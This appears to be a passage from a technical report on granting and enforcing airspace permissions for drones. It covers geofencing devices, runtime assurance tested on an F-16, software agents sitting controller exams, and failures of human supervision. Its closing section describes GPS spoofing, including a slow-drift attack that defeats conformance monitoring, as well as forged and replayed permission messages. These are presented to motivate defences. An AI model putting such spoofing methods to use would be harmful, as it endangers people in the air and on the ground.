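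The expected procedure for an air taxi is more elaborate. The aircraft broadcasts code 7400, which shows on radar that it has lost its link. The remote pilot gives the controller its position, height and course, and an estimate of when the battery will run out. In NASA's example, the aircraft is programmed to land five minutes before the battery would run out. The controller declares an emergency, moves other traffic away, and marks where the aircraft drops below radar coverage. A supervisor alerts the local authorities.

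A stored plan can go out of date during a flight. If the controller has taken back the northern half of the site and the drone's return route still crosses it, a link failure sends the drone into closed airspace. Every amendment therefore has to change the stored plan as well as the survey, and the drone's confirmation should cover both. Until that confirmation arrives, the controller has to assume the drone is following the old limits.

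The link might also fail just before an amendment, so the drone would not receive it. One remedy is a repeated signal confirming that the permission still stands. If the signal arrived every 5 seconds and the drone started home after missing four in a row, it would land about 80 seconds after the last signal it received. The controller could then predict what the drone would do if the link failed. Waiting a full minute before turning back would avoid many needless returns, but the drone would then land about two minutes after the last signal.

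Drones can carry out such fallback manoeuvres reliably under test conditions. During a series of more than 100 small-drone flights at NASA's Langley Research Center, Moore, Balachandran and colleagues introduced hazards on some of them, including encounters with another vehicle, and demonstrated three contingency manoeuvres for responding safely. The researchers chose the hazards, so the flights don't show how the drones would handle unexpected ones.

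### A separate device that enforces the boundary

In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor takes over from a complex controller when a safety limit is about to be broken. Engineers can check a small monitor thoroughly even if the autopilot it supervises is too complicated to verify. Many commercial drones already have geofences, but these usually run on the same processor as the autopilot and rely on satellite positioning alone, so one fault can disable both.

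NASA's Safeguard is a separate unit on the drone with its own position sources. Young and colleagues gave it three nested boundaries. The outermost is the hard limit. Inside it is a terminate line, set back from the hard limit by the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power. Further in is a warning line, set back by that distance multiplied by a factor the operator chooses. The two inner lines move during the flight because a faster drone would travel further. At the warning line, Safeguard signals the autopilot to turn away. At the terminate line, it stops relying on the autopilot and triggers a separate mechanism, such as a forced landing, a parachute or a cut in motor power.

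In one series of flights, the team disconnected Safeguard from the controls and flew the drone across the boundary repeatedly. The device gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another test, a drone flying at 8 m/s approached a closed zone above a road junction. It stopped, backed away and tried again, and was turned back three times. The team then simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning, and Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the closed zone.

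Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, connected the Safeguard device to an explosive cutter on the motor's power wire. They made 48 flights totalling four hours and cut the power on two. One drone flew at the boundary as planned. It was about 30 m up and moving at 4.9 m/s when it began to fall, and it travelled 15 m sideways in the three seconds before it landed.

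The other termination came early because of a real fault. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone climbed unexpectedly, began an emergency descent without holding its position, and drifted towards the boundary in the wind. The safety pilot was trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power. The drone fell inside the boundary, but about 6 m further than a calculation that ignored the air would predict. The team's allowance for this was too small for that flight, and the larger one they chose for the next flight was more than it needed, but two falls are too few to determine the right allowance.

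These buffers take up much of a small block. Falling from a height of 55 m while flying at 10 m/s, the survey drone would travel about 33 m horizontally in still air, or roughly 40 m with the extra 6 m. Multiplying that by 1.5 would put the warning line 60 m inside every edge. The seven legs span 165 m and would just fit across the remaining 180 m, but each leg would have to stop 60 m short at both ends, losing a fifth of its length. Flying more slowly would shrink the buffers but lengthen the survey.

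Safeguard also enforces only the boundaries that the operator loaded before take-off. If the controller takes back the northern half of the site, the device keeps enforcing the original boundary, and the ordinary autopilot has to enforce the change. A data link could update the device, but the extra software would make it harder to verify, and a corrupted message could move the boundary.

### Taking over gradually

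Cutting the power is a last resort, and even a forced landing ends the flight. A control barrier function allows a gentler form of runtime assurance. It is a measure of the remaining safety margin, which the software must never let fall below zero. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used such a measure to blend the pilot's command with an escape manoeuvre:

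command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the safety margin, λ is the software's share of control, and β sets how sharply the software steps in. To find h, the software predicts the escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and takes the smallest margin to any limit along that path. If h is the time in seconds to a geofence and β is 0.1, the software has 5% of the control at 30 seconds, half at 7 seconds and all of it at zero. When the pilot turns away, h grows and control returns to the pilot without anyone switching the system off.

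The researchers tested this system, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for flight research. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew the aircraft five times in September 2024, covering 14 test points. VISTA can fly under an AI pilot, but in these tests a human on board deliberately tried to break the limits.

In the height test, the jet stayed between the floor of 18,700 ft and the ceiling of 22,700 ft, and the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot stopped pushing at the ceiling and pointed the nose down, the software's share of control quickly fell to zero. In the geofence test, the software banked the jet until it flew parallel to the fence, then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the closed side.

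One of the last tests combined the geofence, the floor and a load limit of 4 g (four times the force of gravity). The software began intervening at about 100 seconds and banked the jet to 75 degrees. It returned control at about 150 seconds, when the pilot turned away. The pilot then turned hard towards the fence with the nose down, and the software intervened again at about 180 seconds. It let the pilot pull up from the floor but capped the commanded load at 4 g.

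The jet never crossed the geofence or the height limits. The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the software limited only the command and the jet's response overshot it. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the jet bobbed as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the software. A firmer takeover would reduce this but leave the pilot with less control. The software also intervened higher above the floor than necessary.

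The tests are strong evidence that the method works on a full-size aircraft under hostile inputs, but limited evidence about small drones in gusts, because the mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the jet that ignores wind. In earlier trials of the method, a four-rotor drone stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual wall.

### When limits clash or are wrong

Obeying one limit can mean breaking another. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank needs about 3.9 g, so in the combined test the jet had almost no spare load for climbing. If it had met the fence and the floor with less room, no permitted manoeuvre would have satisfied all three limits. The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and none of the limits covered speed. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

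*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from driving in Singapore. The official handbooks tell drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked car and forbid them to cross a double white line. If a car is parked in a narrow lane beside such a line, a self-driving car can't pass it without breaking one of these rules.

The second example involves two car safety functions that each work correctly on their own. One limits steering at low speed to protect the steering mechanism, and the other brakes when the car strays from its path near an obstacle. On a sharp turn, the steering limit takes the car off its path, the brakes slow it, and the lower speed restricts the steering further. The car can end up stuck in the middle of a junction. The cause was an unfortunate choice of settings, which testing each function separately would not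 reveal.

Engineers have several ways to handle such clashes, the first of which is to act before they occur. Guardrails calculates one escape manoeuvre against the height limits and the geofence together, and starts to intervene while that manoeuvre still works. This protection is guaranteed only while the limits stay fixed, because a controller can lower a ceiling or move a boundary and suddenly leave the drone on the wrong side. The drone's software should therefore test an amendment before adopting it as a hard limit, and report the conflict if it finds no safe way to comply.

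Another option is to check for conflicts between the rules before flight. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe software that takes a model of the vehicle and its rules, then produces either a strategy that satisfies every rule or evidence that none exists. Like the F-16 guarantee, the result depends on the accuracy of the model.

The rules need an order of priority for conflicts that nobody foresaw. Pilots already put emergencies and collision-avoidance alerts ahead of a clearance. A drone could likewise cross the edge of its block to avoid a helicopter, if its designers had ranked the limits beforehand. Safeguard, as tested, has no such ranking, so it would stop the drone at the edge even if staying inside were more dangerous.

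A wrong limit or a wrong measurement is harder to handle, because the enforcer acts on it as if it were correct. Safeguard cuts the power if either of its two satellite receivers fails or if their positions differ too much. Cutting the power is sensible beside a runway, but over a crowd a failed receiver could make a working drone fall on someone. Young and colleagues added positioning from ground transmitters, which doesn't depend on satellites, and applied the data-quality standards for airliners' navigation databases to the boundary points.

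Those measures would not catch a limit that is wrong from the start. If the controller's software measures a ceiling from the wrong reference surface, the survey drone may receive a limit far too close to the ground, and would descend among trees and buildings if it applied the limit at once. The drone can reject an implausible change, such as a ceiling below the tallest obstacle on its route, and hover while it requests confirmation. To catch a plausible error, such as 50 m sent in place of 40 m, the controller must check the value that the drone reads back.

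## How well can controllers oversee software that issues clearances?

Judging a clearance that software has worked out is harder than checking a read-back, which means comparing two numbers. The controller has to decide whether the plan behind the clearance is safe, often while handling other traffic. In simulator exams, software still falls short of the safety standard for trainee controllers. Experiments show that people who supervise automation can be slow to correct its mistakes, or miss them.

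### Two ways to share the work

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe two likely roles for an agent, meaning software that chooses its own clearances. In the first, which resembles management by exception, the agent controls a block of airspace and a human controller steps in if its actions look wrong. In the second, which resembles management by consent, the human keeps control and accepts or rejects the clearances the agent recommends.

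Judging the software's recommendations takes up the controller's time. If 40 drone requests arrive in an hour and each takes 30 seconds, the controller spends 20 minutes of that hour on drones.

The FAA introduced a tool called SMART around Washington in September 2026. It uses about 200 data streams to suggest routes and schedules, and FAA staff are supposed to review each suggestion before acting on it, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. SMART does not issue clearances, and its users are traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, as the head of the company that built SMART stressed in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). Traffic managers can often weigh a suggestion hours ahead, while a controller may have only seconds to judge a clearance.

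### An exam for agents

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control. Its researchers build agents that control simulated traffic. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two of these agents a version of the exam that NATS sets its trainees.

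New trainee controllers take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises in fictional airspace. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers adapted the course's practical part for software. They kept four skills: safety, controlling (well-judged turns, climbs and descents), planning, and coordination (handing each aircraft to the next controller at the agreed height). They left out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. The software agents sent their instructions to the simulator as data.

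The first agent, Hawk, follows rules that the researchers drew up from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials. The second, Falcon, searches for the set of routes and heights that keeps all the aircraft apart and gets them to their exits efficiently. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that the researchers had held back during development. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a separate assessor used the reports to decide the final grades. A candidate must pass every skill to pass the exam.

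| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed on safety even though they kept aircraft the required 5 nautical miles or 1,000 ft apart. The course teaches trainees to issue clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if the trainee never sent another instruction. For example, a controller can stop a climbing aircraft 1,000 ft below crossing traffic and clear it higher once the other has passed. If an agent clears the whole climb at once and plans to turn one aircraft later, separation depends on that second instruction getting through. The report on Hawk listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation in this sense.

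This kind of fault is hard for a controller to spot because the radar shows the aircraft safely apart. The danger appears only when the controller works out what would happen if the radio failed. A conditional authorisation can meet the same standard if it has an end time and the drone has a stored route home, because the drone then leaves without another message.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent that simulates every aircraft's planned path, then simulates what each would do if it lost radio contact. Mallard tries to resolve any conflict it finds in either simulation, starting with the earliest. The researchers planned to have instructors assess it too.

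The grades look reasonably dependable. At least seven instructors independently scored the same 19 recorded exercises, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they were as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees. However, each agent faced only three exercises per round, and Hawk's developers revised it after reading the first reports, so part of its improvement may be specific to this exam. The basic course is also only the first stage of a controller's training.

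In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS blamed limited processing power for one agent's failure. The team had restricted how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could respond in real time, which hurt its long-term planning. Faster code may solve that, but Hawk failed on safety in both rounds, even though its planning improved in the second. According to Aerospace America, the partners also planned a 2026 trial to compare an agent receiving live traffic data with human controllers.

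### What controllers trust

Procter and Rouncefield observed and interviewed controllers in two British operations rooms to study how trust works in control rooms today. Controllers work in regular teams and adjust to one another. They use shortcuts and leave some agreements unspoken with familiar, experienced colleagues, but state their intentions explicitly and work more formally with newly qualified ones. Training and licensing give them a basic level of trust in anyone who has qualified.

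Controllers also learn from experience and from colleagues when their tools can mislead them. They compare one tool with another and follow their training never to rely on one alone. They might at first trust an agent that passed an exam as they would a new colleague, but a software update could change its behaviour overnight, and their experience of the old version would then be a poor guide.

In a second study from November 2026, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon control simulated traffic. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that limited its options. With Falcon, it also showed the planned routes. Hawk decides one clearance at a time, so it has no longer-term plan to show.

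The marks helped controllers diagnose errors. In one case Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers objected that the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, and at that rate closing a gap of 5 nautical miles takes 25 minutes. They also couldn't see why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that should have gone back to navigating for itself.

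The controllers found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon, which changes the plans of several aircraft together. One controller called Falcon's display "a lot to interpret". Understanding an agent did not always make the controllers trust it. They often judged the agents' work to be below professional standards, and repeated lapses made them steadily more negative. The findings are preliminary, and neither November study gives the number of controllers who took part.

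### Language models as controllers

A language model could let an agent speak on the radio, or draft clearances for a controller to approve. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could take the controller's role. They transcribed the radio exchanges from a light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay, gave each model the pilot's 36 transmissions in turn, and compared its replies with those of the real controllers.

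Another language model scored 4,500 of the replies on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were about 4.1 for handling callsigns, 4.1 for conciseness and 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. The best model scored 2.86 for correctness. These scores overstate the models' performance, because the researchers submitted only the replies most similar to the real controllers' in each test condition.

A human expert re-scored 180 of the replies and was more generous, but also rated correctness lowest:

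| Quality | Language-model judge | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign handling | 4.43 | 4.86 |
| Phraseology | 3.24 | 4.30 |
| Correct instruction | 2.89 | 3.79 |
| Overall | 3.12 | 3.91 |

The expert could see the judge's scores while rating, so the two probably agree more than they would have independently. The researchers also measured how closely the wording matched the real controllers' on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best result was 0.31. That figure alone is weak evidence about safety, since controllers can phrase a correct reply in several ways.

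More detailed instructions made the models perform worse. With the longest instructions, they often answered "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance or a handover to another facility, and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. Replacing the models' earlier replies with the real controllers' words largely fixed this, but it also led the models to invent weather data, including the altimeter settings that pilots need to hold their assigned altitude.

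The test covered one flight with a fixed script, so the pilot could never question a bad instruction. The models had no radar picture, and newer models are available. The scores are therefore a better guide to the type of error to expect than to what current models can do. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping such models out of direct control and using them for tasks such as drafting routine transmissions. They also warn that people pay less attention to a speaker who sounds fluent, so a controller may check a well-worded draft less carefully.

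### Four ways supervision goes wrong

**Over-reliance.** People who work with software that is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was wrong, the controllers were worse at detecting a conflict than when they worked without it.

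Measuring controllers' trust in this software does not reliably predict how well they will oversee it. In a simulation by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, each one-point rise in a student's trust, on a ten-point scale, went with a response up to 9.79 seconds slower when the software failed. The researchers repeated the test with another 102 students and found no such effect, as they reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025).

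People can also ignore correct advice. In *Augmented Visual Feedback*, novices with a conflict display rated their workload at 1.53 out of 10, compared with 4.56 without it, and detected conflicts faster and more accurately. They still missed 6.6% of conflicts, although the display was always right. They had only 10 seconds to answer, and some may have distrusted the display.

A supervisor who has to take over from software is slow to do so, because they must first work out what is happening. In Griffiths and colleagues' newer experiment, 204 students each supervised traffic containing 30 conflicts. For half the students, software resolved conflicts by itself. For the rest, it only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the students decided what to do. The software missed the same six conflicts in both groups.

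The students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but resolved about as many. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the minimum separation. The survey drone would fly 121 m in the same time, about two-fifths of the width of its block.

When students felt one point busier than usual, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the software had missed. Supervisors are therefore least able to correct the software at busy times, which is when some people hope it will help most.

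Deciding when to step in is also difficult. Dekker and Woods explored this problem with controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. A controller who intervenes early may overrule a sound plan, while one who waits for proof may run out of time. In the Delft simulations, controllers kept steering drones whose software was supposed to navigate without them, which suggests how strong the urge to act can be.

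Requiring consent helps only if the person giving it notices what is wrong. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to controllers' clearances. Every descent contained a conflict, either between goals within the clearance or between the clearance and what the aircraft's automation was about to do. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially when short of time, and let the automation proceed.

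Olson (1999) reported in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* that they did worst when the clearance was sound but the automation carried it out wrongly. The equivalent for the survey drone would be a screen that offers the controller a ceiling of 60 m while the software sends a volume with the wrong reference surface, so that the drone receives a different limit from the one the controller approved.

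The experiment probably understates the problem, because a real supervisor would see far fewer errors. If software made one bad offer in 1,000 and a controller approved 40 offers an hour, the controller would see a bad one about every 25 working hours. Most simulator sessions would contain none, so researchers have to add errors. In Griffiths and colleagues' simulation, the software missed one conflict in five, which was often enough to keep participants suspicious.

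**Loss of skill.** In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues varied how much automation 16 airline pilots used in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and fly by hand, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Controllers' work is largely this kind of thinking, so they may lose more skill than pilots do.

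Lack of practice can suddenly become a problem. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recalls the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the automatic flight system returned control to the crew after faulty airspeed readings. Investigators listed the absence of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes. The accident shows how little time a person may have to recover lost skills, although it had several causes and so can't show how much skill the crew had lost through automation.

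### Remedies

Showing controllers the software's reasons is the most studied approach, and the results are mixed. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 students in a simulator in Toulouse. Software proposed a solution to each conflict. One display showed only the solution, and the other added a heatmap that was green where an aircraft could safely turn and red where it could not.

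Recordings of brain activity indicated lower mental workload with the heatmap, and participants were more willing to use the tool when it was shown. Both results only narrowly reached statistical significance. The heatmap made no difference to whether participants thought the tool would make them faster or more accurate. In interviews, the experts preferred the plain display and worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen, while the students were open to both. Participants thought it would be more useful for training and planning than for live control.

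The study didn't settle whether giving controllers reasons helps them reject bad proposals. Broader research on automated advice suggests that it can. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which showing people more about how automation works led to a large improvement in accuracy and a medium one in speed, but also made people depend on the automation more. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar result for people managing uncrewed vehicles, although telling them how confident the software was did not help. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in some experiments explanations had the opposite effect, because they made people more inclined to agree with the advice.

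The most useful reasons the software can give for a clearance are probably those a controller can check against the radar. If it marks the aircraft it has considered and leaves a nearby helicopter unmarked, the controller can see the mistake without understanding how the software works. An explanation that only restates why the offered clearance is good gives the controller nothing to check.

Another remedy is to fit the agent's advice to the controller's own style. In simulations reported in Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017), controllers accepted advice more often and responded to it faster when it matched how they solved conflicts themselves. Some of the controllers in Toulouse also wanted tools that learned their individual strategies.

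Controller acceptance is a risky measure of success. An agent that copies a controller's habits may also copy the controller's blind spots, and controllers more easily approve a mistake that looks familiar. Matching a controller's style makes more sense for choices between equally safe options, such as which of two aircraft to turn. The checks for conflicts and lost radio contact should stay the same for every controller.

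The third remedy is to keep people controlling traffic themselves. British controllers must already control traffic for at least 14 hours a month, about 40 minutes per working day, to keep their qualification for a piece of airspace. Procter and Rouncefield suggest that rotating roles and continued hands-on work could counter the loss of skill, but they didn't test either. If an agent took over most clearances, the regulator would have to decide whether supervising it counts towards the 14 hours.

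*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimated a controller's vigilance from brain activity and eye movements, and changed the level of automation when vigilance fell. In a test with 14 controllers, the system kept them more involved in the task. The test covered attention during a session, so it does not show whether controllers keep their skills over months.

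Returning work to an inattentive controller is risky because that person is the least ready to take it. The system could first hand over one simple, non-urgent task, such as a request for a drone flight that is not due to start for ten minutes. To find out whether rotation preserves skill, researchers would have to follow controllers for months and regularly test them with the agent switched off.

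## How can the arrangement be shown to be safe, and who answers when it fails?

Controllers who supervise permission software will miss some of its mistakes, so a regulator needs to know what else would prevent a collision. Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system can fail and the barrier that should catch each failure.

### Six ways a permission can fail

| Failure | Example with the survey drone | Barrier that should catch it |
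|---|---|---|
| The controller grants a wrong limit | The 60 m ceiling is too close to a helicopter route | Margins fixed in advance, and a software check against known traffic and routes |
| The drone's side misreads a limit | Software takes a height above the ground as a height above the ellipsoid | A read-back of the number, unit and reference surface, which the controller's software compares with the approved value |
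| The drone falsely answers "can comply" | It accepts 12 minutes for a plan that needs 13½ | A feasibility check before the reply, and a fixed turn-back time in flight |
| A withdrawal comes too late | A helicopter is 3 km away and the drone needs 75 seconds to land | A stored way out, an agreed notice period, and a controller who can delay the helicopter |
| Two authorities give different answers | The service supplier extends the flight to 10:20 while the tower wants the block at 10:08 | One body with the final say over each block |
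| Someone forges or alters a message | 10:12 becomes 10:42 | A digital signature that covers the limits, the date and the version number |

A second barrier adds much protection only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the drone's software misreads one limit in 1,000 and the read-back check misses one misreading in 20. If the two errors are independent, one limit in 20,000 is misread and not caught. If both sides use the same faulty height conversion, the read-back matches every time and the rate stays at one in 1,000.

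Conformance monitoring can't catch a false "can comply" until the drone has broken the limit, so the drone also needs a turn-back time. The survey drone takes up to 60 seconds to fly home, so it must leave by 10:11 even if it hasn't finished photographing. A 4 m/s headwind would stretch the return to as much as 100 seconds and move the turn-back time to 10:10:20. This safeguard needs only a clock, a position and a cautious wind estimate, so it still works if the original plan was wrong.

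When two authorities disagree, the drone can often obey the stricter one, but this is impossible if one tells it to land and the other tells it to leave the area. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) told the Law Commission that several suppliers could share a volume of airspace if contracts made their responsibilities clear, and that one provider should remain accountable for its safe operation. The British Gliding Association also wanted a single overriding authority for each volume. British law already allows only one air traffic service provider per block, which, according to Bird & Bird's *Aviation Autonomy Phase 2*, makes it difficult to have separate controllers for crewed and uncrewed aircraft in the same area.

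### Grading the risk with SORA

Many regulators grade drone operations with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, the regulators' group that also wrote the six-level automation scale. The CAA introduced a British version in April 2025.

The operator first works out a ground risk class, a number that rises with the drone's size and speed and with the density of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower this number. The air risk class runs from ARC-a, where the drone will hardly ever meet a crewed aircraft, to ARC-d, which includes controlled airspace around airports. A table combines the two classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. The SAIL determines how demanding the safety requirements are and how much evidence the operator must produce. For some requirements at the lower levels, the operator's declaration is enough,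 while the highest levels require checks by an independent body.

Suppose the survey drone is less than 1 m across, can't exceed 25 m/s and flies beyond its pilot's sight over land with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre. Under version 2.5 of the method, its ground risk class is 4. In ARC-d airspace it would need SAIL VI, the most demanding level. SORA lets operators reduce air risk by restricting where and when they fly, if they can show that few crewed aircraft fly there at those times. If the regulator accepts that the half-square below 60 m is ARC-b, the same drone needs only SAIL III.

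SAIL III corresponds roughly to one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours, and SAIL VI to one per million. By the 3/n rule used earlier for reputations, an operator would need 3,000 hours without a loss of control to support the first figure, or 15,000 surveys of 12 minutes each. The second would take 3 million hours, so the evidence for SAIL VI has to come mostly from the design.

The lower grade depends on the drone keeping to its limits. If its software accepts limits the drone can't keep, an aircraft assessed at SAIL III will be flying in airspace that calls for SAIL VI. SORA assesses a type of operation, possibly months ahead, so it can't show whether the software will judge a particular offer correctly. An operator who relies on narrow limits to reduce the air risk should therefore also have to supply evidence that the feasibility check works.

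### Proving properties of a person and a machine together

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of a system has a stated property in every situation the model allows, whereas testing covers only the situations tried. Most such proofs leave out the human operator, but *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) models an air taxi's pilot and its software copilot together.

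The aircraft gets its position from satellite navigation, laser ranging and inertial sensors. The copilot counts a source as reliable if it agrees with at least one of the others within a threshold that depends on height. When the source in use fails this test, perhaps between tall buildings, the copilot tells the pilot and recommends another. It switches sources only if the pilot agrees. In a second scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, and the copilot proposes other sites and gives its reasons.

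At the first level, the researchers wrote a contract for each component, including the pilot, stating what it guarantees to the others, and a program proved that nine properties of the team follow from these contracts. At the second level, they translated the copilot's actual rules into a form that a model checker could search for violations, and ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing.

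One of the nine properties proved is that an aircraft navigates by an unreliable source only if the pilot rejected the warning, the source has just failed, or no reliable source was available a moment earlier. A similar proof for the survey drone might list every way it could still be in the block after 10:12.

The pilot's contract assumes that the pilot agrees or disagrees with every warning at the next step of the model. One of the nine properties, that the operator responds to such warnings, largely restates this assumption. The pilot's response doesn't have to be correct, since all nine properties still hold when the pilot wrongly rejects a warning and keeps flying on the bad source.

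The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often missed conflicts, so it is a strong assumption that people will answer every warning promptly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose requirements on a human. They treat the contract for the human as a description of expected behaviour, to be checked in a simulator or partly enforced by the display, and leave late and missing answers to future work. A proof about permissions should cover a controller who approves without reading and a remote pilot who doesn't reply, and show that in both cases the drone stays out of the airspace or leaves it safely.

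The work also turned up nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, one in its requirements, two in the translation and one in the pilot's expected behaviour. In one of these errors, the rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle ran past its maximum. A ceiling rule that covers only heights below and above 60 m could fail in the same way at exactly 60 m.

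More seriously, the copilot recommended a new source without checking that it was reliable, although its contract required the check. The proof about the team assumed a copilot that behaved better than the real program. The researchers traced the error to a gap between the two levels, which they had developed in parallel with different interfaces. They recommend building the program directly from the verified design.

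### Arguing that a flight is safe

A safety case, like those Hunter and colleagues generate from a template for each flight, can combine a SORA grade, proofs and test results into one argument. A case can look complete and still be wrong. An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had broadly assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades.

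Engineers call a doubt that would undermine such an argument a defeater, and often phrase it with "unless". For example, the battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* sorts defeaters into seven kinds. Its researchers searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 and found six safety arguments, in ten papers, that included them. Each kind could appear in a case for the survey drone:

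| Kind of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Faulty logic | "It has never missed a deadline, so it will meet this one" |
| Changed context | The wind rises after the forecast |
| Weak evidence | The endurance figure comes from flights in calm air |
| Faulty requirement | The ceiling has no reference surface |
| Weak structure | One processor runs both the autopilot and the geofence |
| Deliberate attack | Someone jams the data link |
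| Uncertainty | Random gusts, or a kind of failure that nobody has thought of |

The logical flaws can be hard to spot because the numbers seem to support the claim. One example in the taxonomy is the claim that a drone may fly because the forecast gusts are 17.9 m/s and its limit is 18 m/s, although no forecast is that precise. The survey drone would make the same mistake if it accepted a plan that takes 709 of its 720 seconds in the forecast wind. Another example is the claim that a battery will last eight minutes, based on two flights of one minute each.

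Six arguments are a small sample, and some of the categories overlap. The researchers tried the taxonomy only on their own safety case and haven't tested whether it helps other reviewers find more flaws. They also warn that a fixed list could discourage people from looking for new kinds of failure. But a reviewer who works through seven headings is less likely to stop at the first reassuring number, and the headings take very little effort to use.

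### Forged permissions and false positions

The F3548 standard already requires service suppliers to identify themselves to one another. They must use encrypted connections and access tokens, which are short-lived electronic passes signed by an approved issuer. These protect a message between two suppliers, but the message may pass through several more programs before it reaches the drone.

A digital signature can protect the limits from the sender to the drone. The sender's software condenses the message into a short code and signs the code with a private key. The drone recalculates the code from the message it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed a time from 10:12 to 10:42 in transit, the check fails and the drone rejects the message.

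The signature also has to cover the date and version number, or an attacker could record a genuine permission and replay it the next day. A signature doesn't help if the controller signs the wrong height, so the drone needs a read-back. It also can't get a withdrawal through a jammed link, so the drone needs a regular "still valid" signal.

The remote identification broadcasts that the FAA requires of most drones usually carry no digital signature, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate a drone. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, published a way to sign them, but the FAA doesn't require it. Britain is spending nearly £20.5 million on a "numberplate" system called Hybrid Remote ID, according to the Department for Transport's *Nearly £50 million government backing to power up drone and flying taxi* (2026). Drones will broadcast their identity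 and location and share flight details through a secure online system. Police could then compare the two records, which would make crude imitation easier to detect.

False satellite signals are a more direct threat to a conditional authorisation because they can make a drone's software wrongly calculate that it is inside its limits. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this at White Sands, New Mexico, on a small helicopter drone hovering about 600 m from their transmitter. Their signals made the drone appear to be climbing, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. A drone under the same attack could report a steady height of 55 m while flying at a very different one.

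A slow attack is harder to notice. If the false position drifts by 1 m/s, the survey drone's autopilot corrects for the drift as it would for wind, and the drone uses up its 10 m margin in 10 seconds. The drone also reports the false position to its supplier, so conformance monitoring shows it inside the block. Comparing two satellite receivers, as NASA's Safeguard does, may not reveal the attack because both can follow the same false signal.

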